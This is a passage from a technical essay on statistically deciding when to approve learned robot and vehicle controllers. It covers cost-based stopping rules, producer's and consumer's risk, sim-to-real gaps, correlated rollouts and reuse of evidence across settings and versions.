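More testing also has a cost, so it is worthwhile only if the results might lead to a better decision. The tester must express the cost of testing and the cost of mistakes in the same units to compare them. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a legal search in which reading a document costs £5 and finding a relevant one saves £200.

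Suppose that a false rejection costs $100,000 and a false approval costs $1.9 million, which is a ratio of 19 to 1. The requirement is 0.95, the prior is uniform, and a controller has succeeded in all 57 of its rollouts. Its q is 0.949, just below the threshold. If testing ended now, the tester should reject it, at an expected cost of $94,900. One more rollout could have two results:

1. With probability 58/59 it succeeds. The tester then approves the controller, at an expected cost of $92,100.
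2. With probability 1/59 it fails. The tester then rejects the controller, at an expected cost of $80,100.

The average of the two is about $91,900, so the rollout is worth about $3,000, and the tester should run it if it costs less.

After the 58th success, q passes 0.95 and Jiang and Yang's rule would approve the controller. But the next rollout is now worth even more, about $4,700. Although it has only a 1 in 60 chance of failing, a failure would raise the expected cost of approval to $364,000, compared with $81,000 for rejection. If rollouts cost $100 each, testing should continue. The cost ratio is enough to choose between approval and rejection if testing ends now, but not to decide when testing should end.

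Looking only one rollout ahead can also make testing seem useless when it is not. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) points out that a test has no value if the same action would be best whatever the result, but that several such tests may be valuable together. After 30 successes in 30 rollouts, q is 0.80. One more success would not raise q enough for approval, so a single extra rollout is worth nothing. A block of 100 more rollouts would be worth about $41,000, because the tester could approve the controller if it failed at most twice. The block is therefore worth running if each rollout costs less than about $410.

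The expected cost of a mistake is currently $79,600. If the tester could find out for certain whether the controller was adequate, that cost would fall to zero, so further testing that costs more than $79,600 cannot be justified.

Schultzberg and Frånberg describe the general problem, which assigns a cost to each observation and to each kind of mistake. For many such cost functions, the best or nearly best rule stops when the Bayes factor reaches an upper or lower threshold. With a fixed prior, this is the same as setting two thresholds on q, so the approve, reject or continue rule has a reasonable form. But its thresholds should depend on the cost of a rollout as well as the costs of mistakes.

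Schultzberg and Frånberg consider the choice between costs and error rates "largely one of parameterization", because thresholds on the Bayes factor also limit false positives. Their argument works when the hypothesis to reject is a single value, such as no difference between two versions of a website. For controllers, these thresholds limit false positives only on average, a weakness they share with Zuliani and colleagues' error limit.

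The same comparison applies to tests of other AI systems. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden, and suggests evaluators could start with cheap, minimally intrusive tests.

### Planning a test with both sides' risks

A test that almost never approves a bad controller may also fail many good ones. Engineers call the risk of failing an adequate product the producer's risk, the counterpart of the consumer's risk. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, list three definitions of each:

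| Definition | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Chance of passing at one stated, unacceptable reliability | Chance of failing at one stated, acceptable reliability |
| Average | Chance of passing, averaged over unacceptable reliabilities | Chance of failing, averaged over acceptable reliabilities |
| Posterior | Probability that a product that passed is unacceptable | Probability that a product that failed is acceptable |

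The false approval rate is a classical consumer's risk. The posterior consumer's risk is the deployment risk averaged over all records that would pass. For Jiang and Yang's landing rule, the classical producer's risk is 21% at p = 0.99 and 51% at p = 0.98, if a controller still undecided after 100 rollouts counts as failed.

Wilson and Farrow recommend choosing the length of a test by its assurance, the probability that the product will pass. Assurance is the average of the approval curve over a prior for p. They use separate priors for planning the test and for judging its results. The design prior represents the producer's beliefs, because the producer bears the cost of a failed test. The analysis prior, which helps determine whether the product passes, can be a sceptical prior that the producer's customers would accept.

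For example, a developer may think there is a 60% chance that a controller's p is 0.99 and a 40% chance that it is 0.94. Under Jiang and Yang's rule, the chance of approval is 79% if p is 0.99 and 4% if p is 0.94, so the assurance is 49%. The developer might prefer to improve the controller before paying for the test. The regulator can still judge the results with a uniform prior.

Wilson and Farrow apply the method to emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants, which had to start at least 96% of the time. To have a 50% chance of passing, a generator needed 227 trials with a conventional binomial test, or 279 with a sceptical analysis prior that gave it only a 5% chance of meeting the target. No number of trials could raise the chance of passing, called the assurance, above 80%, because the design prior gave a 20% chance that the generator was inadequate. With 100,000 trials, the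 assurance was 79.4%.

They then updated the design prior with records from 63 similar generators, most of which had failed less than 3% of the time. This reduced the number of trials needed for 50% assurance to 74 with the binomial test and 141 with the sceptical prior, and assurance could now approach 100%. They used the old records only to choose the test length, not as evidence towards passing the new test.

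Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, planned tests for self-driving cars using two years of Californian road data, mainly from Waymo. They counted disengagements, in which a fault requires the human driver to take over. For cars with a constant disengagement rate, they limited the posterior consumer's risk to 8.6% and compared the remaining plans by producer's risk, chance of passing and total test time. Three of the plans were:

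| Vehicle-days of testing | Disengagements allowed | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 10 | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| 965 | 15 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
| 1,302 | 21 | 9.9% | 76.3% |

A plan that allowed no disengagements was much shorter but had a producer's risk of about 31% and only about a 25% chance of passing. Zheng and colleagues let users choose among the plans based on their priorities, and intend to add the costs of wrong decisions in later work.

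Adding those costs can change which plan looks best. The probability that a test ends in a wrong approval is the chance of passing times the consumer's risk, which comes to 5.5% for the shortest plan in the table and 6.6% for the longest. The probability of a wrong rejection is 6.6% for the shortest plan and 2.3% for the longest. Even if testing were free, the longest plan would have a lower expected cost than the shortest only if a wrong approval cost less than about four times as much as a wrong rejection. All three plans have the same consumer's risk, so a plan that passes more cars also passes more inadequate ones. A buyer who considered wrong approvals 19 times as costly as wrong rejections should use the longer test to require fewer disengagements rather than to pass more cars.

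### Starting with a limited deployment

Approval can cover some missions before others. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose introducing a new system gradually, so that the risk of accidents stays acceptable while safe operation builds the case for wider use. They note that this approach is already common among developers of self-driving cars. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the method ties each stage to a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without a failure over a limited future period.

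In a simpler version with the uniform prior, such a deployment would begin slowly. If the operator accepts at most a 10% chance of any failure in each stage, the first stage after 58 successful rollouts could have six missions. If all six succeeded, the next could have seven. Staging reduces the harm from a false approval because the operator can withdraw a poor controller before it has flown many missions. It helps less when a single failure would be catastrophic, and the overall chance of a failure still grows with each stage.

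### Are the costs too hard to state?

Critics of cost-based rules doubt that anyone can supply the costs. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) gives the example of wrongly concluding that the planet is warming. The cost of this mistake is intractable and varies with the decision based on the conclusion, so the paper describes limiting the false positive rate as a reasonable alternative. The same difficulty arises when one controller will be used in several products, because a failed landing might destroy a cheap drone in an empty field or injure someone near a delivery site.

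Stated costs are also easy to manipulate. A false approval mostly harms customers and bystanders, while a false rejection mostly costs the developer time and money. A developer that counted only its own losses would set the ratio of false-approval cost to false-rejection cost too low, and at 1.3 to 1 it could justify approving PPO-10M.

Supporters reply that a fixed threshold does not avoid the problem. In their paper on capability decisions, Jiang and Yang describe conventional thresholds and safety margins as implicit approximations to cost-based rules. Someone who approves controllers at a q of 0.95 acts as though the ratio were 19 to 1, even if no one has considered that number. Stating the ratio lets the people who would suffer from an accident challenge it.

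This reply is strongest against thresholds that people choose by habit. It does not remove the incentive to understate the harm, and a developer can dispute a cost estimate for each case more easily than a single threshold for everyone. A regulator could set the ratio before testing starts, after consulting the people at risk.

The ratio often does not have to be precise. Any value between 1.4 and 27 leads to approving SAC-2M but not PPO-10M, so people who disagree about the costs could still agree on both decisions. But Jiang and Yang's suggested range for safety-critical parts starts at 20 and has no upper limit. At 30 to 1, SAC-2M's q of 0.9645 would fall just short of the required 0.968.

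## Whether test rollouts represent deployment

The posterior rule, the least favourable prior, limits on false approvals and cost-based decisions all assume that test rollouts are independent draws from the operating distribution. If test conditions differ from those in deployment, more rollouts only give a more precise estimate of the wrong success probability. If rollouts share conditions or influence one another, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent rollouts.

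### Conditions the test leaves out

Suppose a controller succeeds with probability 0.99 in every condition the test covers. But 5% of its missions in deployment are in conditions the test left out, such as ice on a sensor, and there it always fails. Its success probability in deployment is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, which is below a requirement of 0.95. Yet a test of 1,000 rollouts would typically have ten failures and give a deployment risk of less than one in a billion.

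A tester who can put an upper limit on the share of missions left out, w, can allow for the worst case by assuming that all of them fail. The success probability under test conditions must then be at least p₀/(1 − w). For a requirement of 0.95 and a uniform prior, the test becomes much longer as w grows:

| Share of missions left out | Success probability needed under test conditions | Rollouts needed, no failures |
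|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 58 |
| 1% | 0.960 | 72 |
| 2% | 0.969 | 96 |
| 3% | 0.979 | 143 |
| 4% | 0.990 | 286 |
| 5% | 1 | No number is enough |

The rollouts themselves contain no information about w. It has to come from knowledge of the deployment, such as weather records or flight logs.

### Simulated and real success rates

Simulation is the most common case of testing under conditions that differ from deployment. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality directly by running the same five controllers on the same 45 table layouts, in simulation and on a real low-cost robot arm. None of the controllers had trained on real data from that arm. The best one was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm and a trained controller, Galaxea 0.5, does the grasping.

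| Controller | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

The simulator ranked the five controllers correctly but overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. That is good enough to choose a controller but not to approve one. If the requirement were 0.70 and the layouts were a random sample of real tasks, the agent's simulated record would give a q of 0.98 under the uniform prior, and its real record would give 0.19.

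Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones.

Other simulators also rank controllers more reliably than they estimate success rates. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found that simulation correctly identified the better of two controllers in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were off by 31 points on average. But even the rankings are not always reliable. Hickok cites a 2026 re-test of SIMPLER, a well-known simulator, where the simulator's ranking of five controllers agreed only weakly with the results of 1,115 real rollouts.

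Simulators can also underestimate real performance. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one controller stacked dishes in 100% of real attempts but only 34% of simulated ones, and stored a marker in 48% of real attempts but 4% of simulated ones. One of the methods compared in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* assumes that the gap between simulated and real performance goes in only one direction, so a tester would have to check that assumption for each simulator and task.

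In principle, a tester could calculate a real-world approval probability from simulated results alone. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) expresses it as the posterior probability that the real success rate exceeds a threshold, given the simulated rate. To calculate it, the tester must know how often controllers with real success rates above and below the threshold reach each simulated rate. Estimating those frequencies would take many controllers tested both in simulation and in the real world, and five are far too few.

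### Correcting simulation with a few real rollouts

A more practical approach is to correct simulated results with a small number of real ones, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does with a method called SureSim. The tester recreates each real test in simulation, runs many more simulations, and estimates real performance as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the matched pairs.

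If the simulator is consistently 20 points too optimistic, the second term removes that bias. The method then gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of rollouts, provided the tester draws both the real and the additional simulated conditions from the deployment distribution.

The main experiment took a controller that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with about 120 other objects. Each of 60 matched evaluations covered one object in five starting positions, with partial credit for grasping it. With 700 additional simulated objects, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of savings, reaching the same width without simulation would have taken over 25% more real testing. For a second controller, with more than 2,100 additional simulations, the saving was over 20%.

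These savings depend on how well simulated scores predict real ones in individual tests. The correlation between them was 0.72 for the first controller and 0.59 for the second. When the second controller was tested from only the three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation brought no benefit. Adding simulations eventually stops helping because the correction comes from only 60 real evaluations. In a check with up to 50,000 simulations, the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000.

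Even a simulator that ranks controllers perfectly can be useless for this correction. In Hickok's data, 57 of the 225 matched runs succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only on the real arm. The variance of the difference between real and simulated outcomes, averaged over the five controllers, is about 0.25, compared with about 0.19 for the real outcomes alone. The basic correction would therefore have made the estimates less precise than using the real outcomes alone. Hickok ran each layout only once in simulation, whereas SureSim averages many simulated runs with slightly different starting positions to reduce noise.

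For a reliable controller, the simulator has to predict rare failures. If real and simulated rollouts each fail 5% of the time, the basic correction helps only if more than half of the real failures also occur in the matched simulations. An interval 0.16 wide is also too wide to show whether most controllers near a 0.95 requirement meet it.

### Rollouts that share conditions

Even when the test covers the right conditions, its rollouts may not be independent. Suppose a tester runs 100 rollouts in ten batches of ten, and all the rollouts in a batch share the same weather and calibration. If the correlation between two outcomes in the same batch is ρ and each batch has m rollouts, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent rollouts is

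n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, the 100 rollouts provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. After 53 independent rollouts without a failure, q is 0.937 for a requirement of 0.95, just too low for approval. Adding new batches helps much more than adding rollouts to existing ones, because with ten batches and the same correlation, the equivalent number of independent rollouts can never exceed 100, however long the batches are.

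This formula is exact for the precision of the observed success rate, but only a rough guide for a record with no failures. If the success probability varies between batches according to a Beta distribution with ρ = 0.1, a controller that exactly meets the requirement passes all 100 rollouts about as often as it would pass 70 independent ones, and the record would be good enough for approval. With ρ = 0.3, the record would be equivalent to only about 43 independent rollouts. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that correlated rollouts need a different likelihood from the one in their rule, but do not develop one.

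### When a long run of successes lowers confidence

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs may stay in a region that the software handles badly, one failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily harder. The paper models clustering with two unknown probabilities, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure follows another failure. Runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

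The assessor states a degree of doubt about independence, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that doubt would give. Take the engineer who is 90% sure that a controller fails at most 1% of the time and wants to show that it fails at most 5% of the time. The table compares complete certainty that rollouts are independent with a 1% suspicion that failures cluster:

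| Successes in a row | Lowest q, independence certain | Lowest q, 1% suspicion of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| 71 | 0.994 | 0.974 |
| 200 | 0.99997 | 0.927 |
| 300 | Almost 1 | 0.82 |
| 500 | Almost 1 | 0.38 |

With a 1% suspicion, q first reaches 0.95 after 23 successes, peaks at 71 and falls below 0.95 again at 160. The worst prior assigns the 1% to a controller that fails just over 5% of the time, but whose rollouts within a test either all succeed or all fail. Such a controller has about a 95% chance of a perfect record, however long the test. A controller that fails independently 1% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of 500 successes in a row. The longer a perfect record gets, the more it therefore favours the first controller over the second.

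No real controller behaves exactly like this, but the paper gives two realistic ways for flawed software to pass every test. The test cases may be easier than real use, or the scoring may miss failures. Running more of the same test can't rule out either one. In the paper's self-driving example, a few failures among many successes can let confidence eventually approach certainty, because they show that outcomes vary.

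The fall also disappears if the software might be perfect. With 70% confidence in perfection and a 1% suspicion of clustering, a long run of successes raises the lowest confidence towards about 98.6%. Perfection is sometimes plausible for a simple nuclear protection system, but few engineers could claim that a neural network might never fail.

### Moving to a new place or version

A controller's success probability can change when it moves to a new place or when engineers retrain it. Zhao and colleagues extend their worst-case method to this problem. Suppose a self-driving car completes the 69 million fatality-free miles from their earlier example in city A, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor then states a confidence, φ, that the car is no more dangerous in city B than in city A. The number of fatality-free miles it still needs in city B depends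 heavily on φ:

| Confidence that city B is no worse, φ | Further miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the assessor needs more than twice as many miles in city B as in city A. The assessor began in city A 90% confident that the car was very safe, but is less confident that city B is no worse. Someone with equally strong evidence about city B itself could start again there and need only 69 million miles.

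More evidence from the old setting can even make the new test longer. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' formula to two versions of a controller. The engineer is 90% sure that the old version fails at most 1% of the time and 95% sure that the new one is no worse. The aim is a q of at least 0.95 that the new version fails at most 5% of the time:

| Successes of the old version, no failures | Rollouts needed for the new version, no failures |
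|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 19 | 21 |
| 40 | 18 |
| 100 | 28 |
| 200 | 52 |

At first, the old version's successes suggest that both versions are good. But the worst prior assigns the 5% doubt to the possibility that the old version never fails and the new one fails just over 5% of the time. A long perfect record fits this possibility better than one in which the old version fails 1% of the time, so further successes can eventually count against the new version. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". Some direct evidence about the new version, such as a review of what changed, would help more than further tests of the old one.

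*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* assumes such direct evidence. It considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, compared with 14% of winter ones. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones as evidence that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

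The benefit soon levels off. The paper reports that, after 200 summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the lowest confidence from 0.844 to 0.899. Both values seem too high for a worst case, because some priors that satisfy all the stated beliefs give 0.827 and 0.847. The exchange rate of roughly eight to one is therefore best treated as an illustration. It also applies only to a move towards easier conditions, because an assessor moving from summer to winter would have little reason to believe that winter was no worse.

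### Using old results to predict new ones

Old results can also help without counting as evidence about the new setting. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a neural network that predicts how well a controller will do in a given situation. The tester applies the network to many situations from the new setting and corrects its predictions with a small number of real tests there. SureSim uses the same correction, but *X4Val* needs no matched pairs because it replaces the simulator with the network.

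They tried it in three cases:

- A driving controller trained and tested in the United States was moving to Germany. The American results reduced the variance of its estimated average error by 15% to 20%.
- A new version of a driving controller had 200 tests of its own, and five earlier versions had 1,000 each. The earlier results reduced the variance by 38.4%, which made the 200 tests worth about 325.
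- A real robot had stacked blocks 100 times, and a separately trained controller had done so 5,000 times in simulation. The simulated results and 200 photographs of real starting positions also reduced the variance.

If the old results are misleading, the predictions get worse and the method saves less testing, but the correction still removes the bias. But the method still needs a representative sample, because the tests and situations in the final estimate must come from the deployment distribution. Its confidence intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation, which is least reliable when failures are rare, as they usually are when a good controller is up for approval.

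### Separate results for each condition

The simplest way to protect against a change in the mix of conditions is to keep a separate posterior for each condition. Jiang and Yang define a success probability for each operating condition, but their rule uses only the average. Suppose a controller succeeds in all 100 calm rollouts and in 17 of 20 windy ones. Under uniform priors, the posterior means are 0.990 and 0.818. The expected success rate is then 0.98 if 5% of missions are windy and 0.90 if half are. The tester can calculate both rates without another rollout, but not from the combined record of 117 successes in 120 alone.

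Testing each condition separately takes more rollouts. At a requirement of 0.95, approving a controller separately in four kinds of weather takes at least 232 rollouts, compared with 58 for approving its average performance. Salako and Muhammad describe much narrower categories for self-driving cars, such as dry urban driving by day at a signalised junction, at 10 to 15 m/s with one software version. A car's computer may make thousands of decisions in such a category, but a landing controller might have only a few rollouts in each.

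Simulation can show which conditions need the most real rollouts. Hickok compared one controller trained and tested in simulation with another trained and tested on the real arm. Their success rates across 15 combinations of task and object type had a correlation of 0.86, so they tended to do worse on the same combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses the results so far to choose the next real test, varying camera position, table height and object position within a limit of 100 trials. Rollouts chosen this way are not random draws from the operating distribution, so the tester cannot calculate q just by counting successes and failures.

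### Sharing evidence between conditions

A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate posteriors and a single average. It treats the success probabilities in different conditions as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the results. Estimates for conditions with few rollouts then also use evidence from the others.

For example, suppose earlier tests suggest that success probabilities vary between conditions according to a Beta(8.73, 0.27) distribution, which has a mean of 0.97. After ten successes in ten rollouts in a new condition, the posterior mean is 0.99, compared with 0.92 under a uniform prior. After seven successes in ten, it is 0.83, compared with 0.67 under the uniform prior. The good results elsewhere make a condition with three failures look better than its own record suggests, which could hide a weakness.

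The model also depends on an estimate of how much conditions differ, which is imprecise when the test covers only three or four conditions. The model assumes that a new condition resembles the tested ones as much as they resemble each other, but ice on a sensor, for example, may not resemble anything in the test. A hierarchical model is therefore most useful for small differences, such as those between days or between robots of the same design.

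### Staged deployment and renewed approval

Real missions are the only rollouts certain to take place under deployment conditions, so staged deployment provides representative rollouts as well as limiting the number of early failures.

In the example with 5% of missions in untested conditions, a first stage of six missions has only a 26% chance of including such a mission. Raising that chance to 90% takes 45 missions. The early missions must also be typical of deployment. If an operator starts with daytime flights in good weather, those flights provide little evidence about performance in storms at night, so the controller is still untested when it first flies in a storm.

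Approval should therefore apply only to a specific version of the controller and a stated range of conditions. Similarly, *Physical AI* notes that corrections for simulation error hold only for the controllers and conditions for which they were measured. After an update, the safest course is to test the new version from the beginning, which takes few resources in simulation but may take many on real hardware.

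A developer who updates a controller every week may not be able to repeat a long hardware test after each update. Grouping several updates into one release would reduce the number of tests. Evidence from earlier versions can shorten each test, but only if the developer can justify high confidence that the new version is no worse. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations the developer did not mean to affect. More training also did not always raise the observed success rate of Jiang and Yang's lander.
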